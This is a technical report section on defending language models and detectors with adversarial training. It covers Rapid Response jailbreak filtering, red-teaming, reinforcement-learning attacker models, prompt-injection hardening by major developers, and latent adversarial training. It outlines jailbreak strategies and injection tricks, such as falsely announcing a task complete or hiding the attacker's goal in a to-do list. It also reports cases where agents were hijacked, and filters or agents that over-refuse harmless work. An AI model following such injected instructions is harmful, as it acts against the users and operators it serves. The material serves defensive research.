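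The correction changes the threshold but not the order in which the detector ranks inputs. If the detector scores an attack lower than most harmless inputs, no threshold will catch that attack without blocking most harmless inputs too. The formula also requires accurate probabilities, and a network that has memorised five attacks is unlikely to provide them.

The base rate may also be uncertain. If an audit of 10,000 inputs finds no attacks, the upper limit on the base rate is 0.03%. At that rate, the correction is only −8.1, and the input in the example has a 23% probability of being an attack instead of 0.1%.

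A defender can avoid estimating π by using only harmless inputs to set the threshold, for example at the score that only 0.1% of them exceed. This controls false alarms and needs no captured attacks, but it leaves the detection rate unknown.

### Adversarial training with rare classes

Most research on adversarial training with imbalanced data has used image datasets in which some classes have far fewer training examples than others. Researchers can still compute as many attacks as they like on the few images in those classes. A defender with a few malicious files and a way to generate working variants would be in a similar position.

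Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in each of five classes and 50 in each of the other five. After ordinary training, clean accuracy was about twice as high on the common classes as on the rare ones. After PGD training, it was about 16 times as high, and the network misclassified every unattacked test image from three of the rare classes.

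Cho and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which each input has n numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers average η in the common class and −η in the rare class, and the common class is r times as frequent. The best classifier adds up the numbers and compares the total with a threshold.

An attacker who can change every number by ε brings the two averages closer together, so the input gives weaker evidence about its class. The best robust classifier therefore relies more on the fact that one class is common, and shifts its threshold further against the rare class. With n = 2, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 5, the robust error rates are:

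| Classifier | Common class | Rare class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 10.1% | 44.5% | 15.8% |
| Best for attacked inputs | 3.3% | 66.7% | 13.8% |
| Threshold set as if classes were equally common | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

Adversarial training lowers the overall robust error, as intended, but raises the error on the rare class. A defender who looked only at the overall figure would miss this. In this model, moving the threshold fixes the problem for the rare class but increases errors on the common class.

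Real networks are harder to correct. Wang and colleagues trained a network to tell 50 horses from 5,000 cats, giving the horses increasing weight. With equal weights, adversarial training gave 0% robust accuracy on horses and about 100% on cats. When each horse counted 150 times as much as a cat, robust accuracy was about 50% on both, which is no better than guessing. In ordinary training, giving the horses extra weight reduced accuracy on cats only slightly.

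Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each network separates the classes. If there is a wide gap between the classes, the boundary can settle there whatever the weights are. After adversarial training, the classes overlapped much more, so moving the boundary in favor of one class hurt the other.

#### Better ways to handle rare classes

One remedy adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data to that class's score during training. A class with 20% of the images gets −1.6, and one with 0.5% gets −5.3. For the network to predict the rare class during training, that class's own score has to be 3.7 points higher than the common one's. The developer drops the added term after training, so the rare class keeps this advantage when the network is used. The adjustment works in the opposite direction from the −13.8 correction because it is meant to treat all classes equally,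 however rare they are.

Another remedy is to change the attacks used in training. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Long Tail* that a network biased towards common classes also produces biased attack examples, so they use a larger perturbation budget for rare classes and a smaller one for common classes.

Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, combine both ideas with a record of which classes the network confuses under attack. They give extra weight to the classes with the most errors and push apart the pairs it confuses most. In their CIFAR-10 test, the most common class had 50 times as many training images as the rarest. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was:

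| Training method | All classes | Eight rarest classes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 26.3% | 13.2% |
| With budgets that vary by class | 30.9% | 18.6% |
| With the class-share adjustment | 32.0% | 22.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues' full method | 35.3% | 27.9% |

The class-share adjustment seems to contribute much of the method's benefit. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from a TRADES version of their method, robust accuracy on the rare classes fell from 27.1% to 20.5%, a larger drop than from removing any other part.

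Robust overfitting is also worse for rare classes. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with a network trained with the class-share adjustment, robust accuracy on rare classes fell from 22.0% at the best checkpoint to 8.7% at the end of training, while overall robust accuracy fell from 35.9% to 29.4%. A defender who stops training early to avoid this needs enough rare examples to measure the decline, and five may be too few.

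Cho and colleagues reduced the problem by first training a separate network on a balanced dataset, which they made by repeating images from rare classes and leaving out some from common ones. They then trained the main network on all the images while keeping its outputs close to those of the separate network. Robust accuracy on the rare classes peaked at 36.9% and was still 36.2% at the end of training.

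These results probably overstate how well the same methods would work with captured attacks. An imbalance of 50 to one is mild compared with a million to one. The rare images were a random sample of their class, while captured attacks may all use the same trick. The tests also gave every class equal weight, so a method that finds more attacks by raising many more false alarms could do well on them. That method could be useless in a system where almost every input is harmless.

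### Rapid Response

Language models can also help when only a few samples are available, by writing many different versions of a captured attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give help it is trained to refuse. Their defense was an input filter, a separate model that reads each prompt and decides whether to block it.

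The most successful version of their method has four steps:

1. Catch a successful jailbreak after the system has answered it.
2. Ask a language model to summarise how the jailbreak works and write new prompts that use the same approach to ask for other kinds of harmful help.
3. Retrain the filter on the captured jailbreak, its variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Reset the blocking threshold so that the system refuses the same share of training prompts as before.

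This is adversarial retraining, because the variants are a fixed set and the language model does not select them to fool the current filter.

Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies: repeatedly rewriting a prompt until it worked, hiding the request in a writing or programming task, telling the model to give a warning instead of refusing, filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers, leading up to the request over several turns, and putting the request in code. For each strategy, they gave the defence one successful example and generated 1,000 variants.

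They tested the retrained filter on new prompts that used the same strategies and on prompts that altered them, for example by using a different code or a longer list of examples. Averaged over three language models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for the original strategies and more than 15-fold for the altered ones.

The variants were essential. Peng and colleagues also tried oversampling the single captured example, repeating it until the training set was as large as with 1,000 variants. The average attack success rate over both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

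They also tried methods that don't retrain the filter. In one, a language model wrote text-matching patterns for the captured jailbreaks and their variants. The patterns cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered ones. Another method showed the filter the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt. This method kept more of its effect on altered strategies, although retraining worked best overall.

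#### The effect on harmless prompts

Every method made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The retrained filter caused the smallest increase. Since Peng and colleagues had reset its threshold to keep refusals roughly constant, most of the improvement must have come from telling jailbreaks and harmless prompts apart more accurately. But they also trained the filter on WildChat prompts, which the original filter had probably never seen, so refusals might increase more for users whose prompts are different.

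Some of the variants were not attacks. One was supposed to ask how to make a bomb from household items but instead asked for help building a community alarm for emergencies. If such a prompt is labeled as an attack in the training set, the filter learns to block a harmless request. Text is easier to vary than a malware file, but a defender still has to check that each variant is a valid attack.

#### What the result depends on

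The experiment assumes that someone can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. Peng and colleagues used a large language model to judge whether each answer was harmful. In real use, such a check can be slower and more expensive than the filter because nobody is waiting for its result. However, an attack that gets past both the filter and the later check never reaches the training set.

The altered strategies are also an easier test than an adaptive attack, because Peng and colleagues chose them in advance and did not search for weaknesses in the retrained filter. They acknowledge that attackers who understand the method might design attacks around it. The 15-fold reduction applies only to variations on known strategies, because the experiment did not hold out an entire strategy.

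### Use and later tests

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic introduced safeguards for Claude Opus 4 that were intended to prevent the model from helping people develop biological weapons, and they included Rapid Response. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) say in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses the method and that OpenAI has proposed similar ones for agents.

Anthropic looks for samples in several ways. Its monitoring models check conversations afterwards, outside companies watch public forums and black markets, and it pays people between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting certain jailbreaks. The payments bring in working jailbreaks that Anthropic might otherwise see only after someone had misused them.

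In a report on these safeguards, Anthropic describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system. It split the prompts by date and trained a filter on variants of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting by date is a better test than splitting at random, because attackers may have changed their methods over time. But both halves came from the same exercise, so many of the later attacks could have reused earlier tricks. The earlier half also contained about 8,000 prompts, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with only a handful of attacks. The retrained filter wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%, which would be a serious problem for biologists.

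Other work also supports regular updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an existing filter had limited success against three kinds of jailbreak unlike its training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) points out that harmless users change their behaviour too. A filter therefore needs training on recent harmless prompts as well as recent attacks, or it may start blocking ordinary requests.

In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) applied a similar approach to prompt injection and tested it against adaptive attacks. They had a language model write a larger training set from examples of documents, user requests and malicious goals. Harmless sentences far outnumbered malicious ones, so they reweighted the loss to balance the two classes. Their detector classifies each sentence by its meaning and by how much it changes the meaning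 of the user's request and the surrounding text, then removes any sentence it flags as malicious.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, the detector cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 59.6% to 0%. When an attacker could repeatedly adjust the injected text against the defended agent, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.5% without a defence. The detector also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked, from 65.8% to 57.6%.

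Adding paraphrased attacks to the training brought the success rate of adaptive attacks down to 0% in some settings, with a further modest loss of completed tasks. These simple variants helped against a much stronger attack even though they were not optimised to fool the detector. The extra training greatly improved security on banking tasks with little loss of usefulness, but on software-development tasks it reduced usefulness considerably and improved security little.

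Captured samples come from attackers, and Huang and colleagues showed that attackers can corrupt retraining by tainting about 1% of the data. It is therefore important to test a retrained filter before using it, even though testing delays the repair.

### The delay before a repair

Retraining protects only against attacks that come after the new filter is in place. The delay is the time to notice the attack plus the time to repair the filter, and noticing can take much longer than repairing.

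Suppose people use a jailbreak 100 times a day, and the defender notices it after 20 days and takes three more days to repair the filter. The jailbreak will have worked 2,300 times. Repairing the filter in one day instead of three would prevent 200 of those uses, while noticing the jailbreak after 10 days instead of 20 would prevent 1,000.

Anthropic says it can make a new filter in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, but deploying it can take days. It expects to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days, though attacks that expose a fundamental flaw could take weeks or months to address. In 2025 it predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak that worked across its main areas of concern would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. One such jailbreak every 30 days, each fixed in three days, would fit that prediction.

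Whether this is enough depends on how much harm an attacker can do before the repair. Anthropic assumes that someone developing a biological weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months, so losing access after a few days would be a serious setback. If a single answer or fraudulent payment does the damage, the repair comes too late for the first victim. Peng and colleagues say Rapid Response may be inadequate on its own when one harmful output can cause substantial damage.

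Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Claude Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the jailbreak that led to US export controls in over 99% of cases. This shows that a company can largely block a known technique, but the figure doesn't cover new variations on it.

In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's claim that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that nobody had answered emails about such problems. In July, the researcher and several colleagues had described ways to bypass the chatbots' protections. If this jailbreak was one of them, it had gone unfixed for more than four months, although training a new filter takes less than an hour.

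## Generating attacks before any have been captured

Rapid Response needs at least one captured jailbreak, but defenders of language models can also write their own attacks. This is easier with text than with malware, because a prompt is already the model's input, while a change computed on a malware detector's features may not correspond to any working file. To check whether a prompt injection works, the defender can run the agent in a simulated environment and see whether it follows the injected instruction, for example by sending money.

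Defenders have a much harder time knowing which attacks to generate when no perturbation budget limits the text, as with prompt injections. They may generate thousands of attacks but cover only a few kinds.

### Human red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) used it to produce training data for a classifier that should almost never miss. A language model added one sentence to a short story excerpt, and the classifier was meant to block any addition in which a character got hurt. These injuries stood in for the catastrophic failures of a future system.

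After ordinary training on 166,210 labelled excerpts, the classifier went through three rounds of attack and retraining:

- Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored as safe, which added 1,492 training examples.
- A language model paraphrased the contractors' attacks, adding 12,514.
- Contractors attacked again with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

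Many of these examples were not valid attacks. Human labellers checked every example and found an injury in 46% of the handwritten ones, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted ones. Those without one were added to the training data labelled as harmless.

Ziegler and colleagues then measured how long contractors needed to find one new failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
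|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Finding a failure now took about twice as long, which is a modest gain. Someone working a 40-hour week without the tool would still find about 55 failures, compared with 120 before.

An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. On 100,033 new excerpts, which contained 2,447 injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two. The training also had no visible downside. Both classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the story generator could try again, and raters liked the filtered stories as much as the unfiltered ones.

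In the experiment, attacks that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start rather than being introduced by retraining. The contractors had not found all of them. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they used a different approach.

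### Rewarding a model for successful attacks

Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to generate attacks and failed. Developers now routinely train attacker models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned a reward. The attacker model writes an injection, the defender's agent reads it, and the attacker earns a reward if the agent follows the injected instructions. Developers then train the agent on the successful injections.

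One common version has the attacker write several injections for the same task and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the attacker writes six injections and two work. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of 1.41 and each failure −0.71. If only one works, its advantage is 2.24, so a rare success has more influence on training.

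If none of the six attacks in a group works, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. When one injection in a thousand succeeds against the agent, only 0.6% of groups contain a success. So even a defender who generates attacks can run short of successful ones once the agent is hard to fool.

The same approach works for a separate filter. A talk listed by SecWest, which runs security conferences, describes a prompt filter that started with no captured attacks. Its developers listed the goals an attacker might have and ways to disguise each one, had a language model write prompts for the combinations, and used an automated judge to check the labels. Since real attacks on the finished filter were rare and irregular, they had agents attack it continuously. They retrain it on its confirmed failures and on harmless prompts it wrongly blocked, and release a new version only if it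 still catches enough attacks without too many false alarms.

### What the large developers do

#### Google

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google attacks its own Gemini models. In the main scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, one of which contains instructions to forward private information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know what the private information is or exactly what the user has asked, so an automated search tunes a single injection to work across many invented users and secrets. A real attacker could use the same approach to target many people with little effort.

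Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks found this way. Shi and colleagues report that this made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, and they dispute the view that adversarial training always makes a model worse. They also found that a more capable model can be easier to hijack because it follows instructions better, including the attacker's.

They don't consider the training sufficient, because nobody can list every possible attack. In a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models, attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

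#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that generates prompt injections against an agent that operates a web browser. The attacking model can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before settling on it. This gives the attacker much more to learn from than knowing only whether the injection succeeded. In one example, it planted an email containing an injection in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

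OpenAI trained the browser agent on such attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released the new version in December 2025. The attacker had found some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI gave no success rate for the agent before or after the update.

*GPT‑Red* (2026) gives figures for a later OpenAI attacker, also called GPT-Red. OpenAI trained it by self-play, alongside a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for each hijack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find new ones. Wallace (2026), in *GPT‑Red*, calls this the largest documented training run devoted to the safety of language models.

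In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

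OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-Red put its attacks directly into the conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of them. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, so this result may not hold for attackers that use other methods. OpenAI reported a much higher failure rate, 3.77%, for attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

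OpenAI describes a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company tested the model with its latest internal attackers and retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which helps catch the kind of forgetting seen in continual training on images.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to make its models resist injections. It shows them simulated web pages with hidden instructions and rewards them for not complying. It tests its browser agent against an internal attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work.

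Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

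| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition, per attempt | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's attacks placed in the conversation | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks hidden in material an agent reads | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the attackers, the tasks and the number of attempts all differ. They also don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, since each new model differs from the last in many other ways. Isolating that effect requires an experiment that trains the same model on different sets of attacks.

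### Variety and quantity

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attack tool that succeeds more often also produces better training data.

He and colleagues took two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train an attacker model with reinforcement learning. They used each tool to attack two small open models on 560 simulated tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In reward training, the model attempted the tasks itself and earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. In copy training, the model learned to repeat what its original version had done when there was no injection.

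For the test, they used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks that the models had not trained on. One was a fixed attack that imitated the formatting of a chat. The other two were adaptive and could try about 250 versions of an injection on each task. The last two columns give the attack success rate under whichever of the three attacks did best:

| Model | Attack tool | Training tasks broken | Attacks collected | After reward training | After copy training |
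|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many of Qwen3-4B's training tasks as RL-Hammer did. But after reward training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks, attackers hijacked the model on 19 of the 40 test tasks, compared with 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. Training on the larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons.

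The sample is small, and three of the four gaps amount to only one or two tasks. I read the results as good evidence that a larger collection need not help, but weak evidence that it does harm. The rates are also high because He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which fixed attacks had already worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B. Zorz therefore advises reading the figures as a stress test on known weak spots (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026).

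#### Rewordings of the same trick

He and colleagues suggest that both tools kept reusing a few tricks. Once an attacker model fools the agent by claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can collect reward on task after task with the same claim. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker met the variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

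To test this explanation, He and colleagues needed to count tricks instead of wordings. A language model read each successful injection and described how it redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then looked for 32 basic tricks that, in combination, could reproduce all the descriptions:

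minimise ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The columns of X are the embedded descriptions, the columns of D are the basic tricks, and Γ records how much of each trick goes into each description. The first term is small when the combinations match the descriptions closely. The second penalises combinations of many tricks, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The tricks they found include announcing that the current task is complete and issuing new instructions, and presenting the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list so that it looks like part of the work.

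He and colleagues then had a language model grade how fully the tricks in a collection accounted for an unseen attack, and converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool keeps finding new tricks, its growing collection should account for more of the unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising, or fell slightly, after early training.

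This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. He et al. had not checked the grades against human judgement, and they don't claim that a lack of variety was the only cause.

#### A reward for new tricks

Their own attack tool uses the grade as a second reward:

novelty reward = success × (1 − share already explained)

Success is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. A successful attack gets a reward of 0.1 if known tricks explain it almost completely (a grade of 0.9), and 0.8 if they barely explain it (a grade of 0.2). A failed attack gets no reward however original it is, so the attacker can't gain by writing nonsense.

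The tool compares novelty and success separately within each group of injections. If all six injections in a group work, the attacker can learn nothing more from comparing their success, but the least familiar one still scores highest for novelty. The tool rebuilds its list of tricks every 25 training steps and keeps earlier examples. Without those examples, the attacker could drop an old trick and return to it once it counted as new again, much as the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' game went back to their old words.

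The new tool broke 70.5% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, more than either of the other tools. Its attacks were also better for training. Training on them with the same two methods gave worst attack success rates of 20.0% and 2.5% on Qwen3-4B, and 10.0% and 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Its coverage of unseen attacks reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

Variety may not explain all of this gain. The new tool also collected more attacks than the others, and it worked on 12 tasks at each step while they worked on four. A fairer test would use the same tasks for every tool and the same number of attacks from each for training. Still, the result fits the findings for Android malware, where REPLICANT's more varied examples also gave better protection.

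#### The loss of usefulness

An agent can avoid every injection by refusing to do anything, so robustness has to come with a measure of useful work. The next table gives the share of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks that each model completed when nobody attacked:

| Trained on attacks from | Qwen3-4B, reward | Qwen3-4B, copying | Llama-3.1-8B, reward | Llama-3.1-8B, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks (original model) | 61.9% | 61.9% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
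| RL-Hammer | 54.6% | 49.5% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| PISmith | 60.8% | 53.6% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| He and colleagues' tool | 59.8% | 58.8% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

Copy training on the two older collections reduced Llama-3.1-8B's usefulness by more than half, so some of its apparent robustness may have come from failing to carry out tasks.

The reward encourages this. An agent that ignores the injection but stops before finishing the user's task gets no reward, just like one that obeys the attacker, and the score doesn't show which decision was wrong. The problem is specific to prompt injection. A model can refuse a jailbreak outright because the user's request is harmful, but an agent that finds an injection in an email still has to use the rest of the email.

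He and colleagues therefore trained the agent to make two checks before each action: whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether every planned action serves the user's request. They also gave feedback on individual words. During training, the defender knows exactly which text is the injection, so it can compare how likely the model would be to write each word under opposite orders:

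word reward = log [ probability if told to ignore the injection / probability if told to obey it ]

If a word has a 30% probability under the first order and 10% under the second, the reward is about +1.1. A word with probabilities of 1% and 20% gets about −3.0, which the method then limits so that no single word dominates. The agent gets these hints only in training, so it has to recognise the injection without them in use.

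With both additions, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, only three tasks more than the original model, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2%, only one task more. The word reward seems to have mattered most for usefulness. Without it, Qwen3-4B completed 60.8%.

#### Results under adaptive attack

He and colleagues tested the complete method on three models with two adaptive attacks. One explores a tree of rewrites and abandons the weakest branches, and the other keeps a varied pool of injections and mutates them. If another team had already trained one of these models against injections, He and colleagues tested that version too.

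| Model | Defence | Tree search | Mutation search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Its built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

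The reductions on the two larger models are too big to be chance. The exact rates are much less certain, because each hijacked task out of 40 adds 2.5 percentage points. Even the 0% result is compatible with a true rate of about 7% on tasks like these.

Stronger attackers would probably do better. The model writing the injections had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. The training and test tasks also shared some tools and attacker goals, such as sending money to a particular account. He and colleagues went through the cycle only once, collecting attacks against the original model and then training on them. In this report's terms, that is adversarial retraining, which can't find weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. They suggest a second round might be hard to start, because an attacker model that almost never succeeds has too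 little to learn from.

### Latent adversarial training

Another approach avoids writing attacks altogether. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, which its layers transform one after another until the last layer predicts the next word. The numbers in between are called activations. Latent adversarial training changes the activations directly instead of searching for a prompt that would change them:

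min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(h(x) + δ), y ) ]

Here h is the part of the network before the chosen layer and g is the part after it, both with parameters in θ. The input x might be a plain request for help with a crime, and y the refusal that the developer wants. The change δ pushes the activations towards a harmful answer, and training gets the rest of the network to refuse anyway. This is Mądry and colleagues' objective with the attack applied to the activations instead of the input. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had similarly generated adversarial examples for the inner layers of a digit classifier.

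Words are discrete, so PGD can't follow a gradient to change "send" slightly. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels, without needing a sentence that produces the changed activations.

The method can therefore replace the search for wordings. A developer who has never seen a jailbreak can train against changes to the activations that have the same effect, and a single change may represent many different prompts. But the developer still has to supply the harmful requests and the right answers, so the method gives no direct training against kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

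Training against changes to activations also brings back the problem of validity. Some changes within the budget may match no possible text, and training against them can make the model less useful with no benefit. Some real prompts may move the activations much further than the budget allows, as working malware did in feature space. A distance between activations has no obvious meaning, so it is hard to choose ε without testing the trained model on real prompts. For the same reason, the method can't replace red-teaming as a test.

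Liu and colleagues tried a similar method on their injection detector, which classifies sentences from their embeddings. Instead of training on paraphrased attacks, they trained one version with PGD on the embeddings. This made the detector more robust, so the invalid examples were a useful substitute, as they had been for botnet traffic. Training on the paraphrases, which are real text, still tended to work somewhat better. The detector is a small classifier, so the comparison may not hold for the inner layers of a large language model.

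### How these defences fare against adaptive attackers

Training on generated attacks works very well against fixed attacks. In He and colleagues' tests, five fixed attacks succeeded against SecOPD's version of Qwen3.6-27B only 0.5% of the time on average, while the mutation search succeeded on 30% of the 40 hard tasks. The choice of tasks accounts for some of that gap, but other studies also found fixed attacks easier to stop. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, including nearly all those that disguised the request in a fixed way. Most of the successful attacks adjusted to the models' answers. Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat defences that had done well on a fixed test set.

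Attackers also succeed more often when they keep trying. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, an injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. In a more restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts.

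No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will face.

OpenAI argues that its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it has more computing power and can read the agent's private reasoning. The company hopes to find new attacks before criminals do, and some of the strategies its attacker has found suggest that this is possible. But outsiders choose their attacks after the defence is in place, and they can keep trying where OpenAI's attacker has stopped looking. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.
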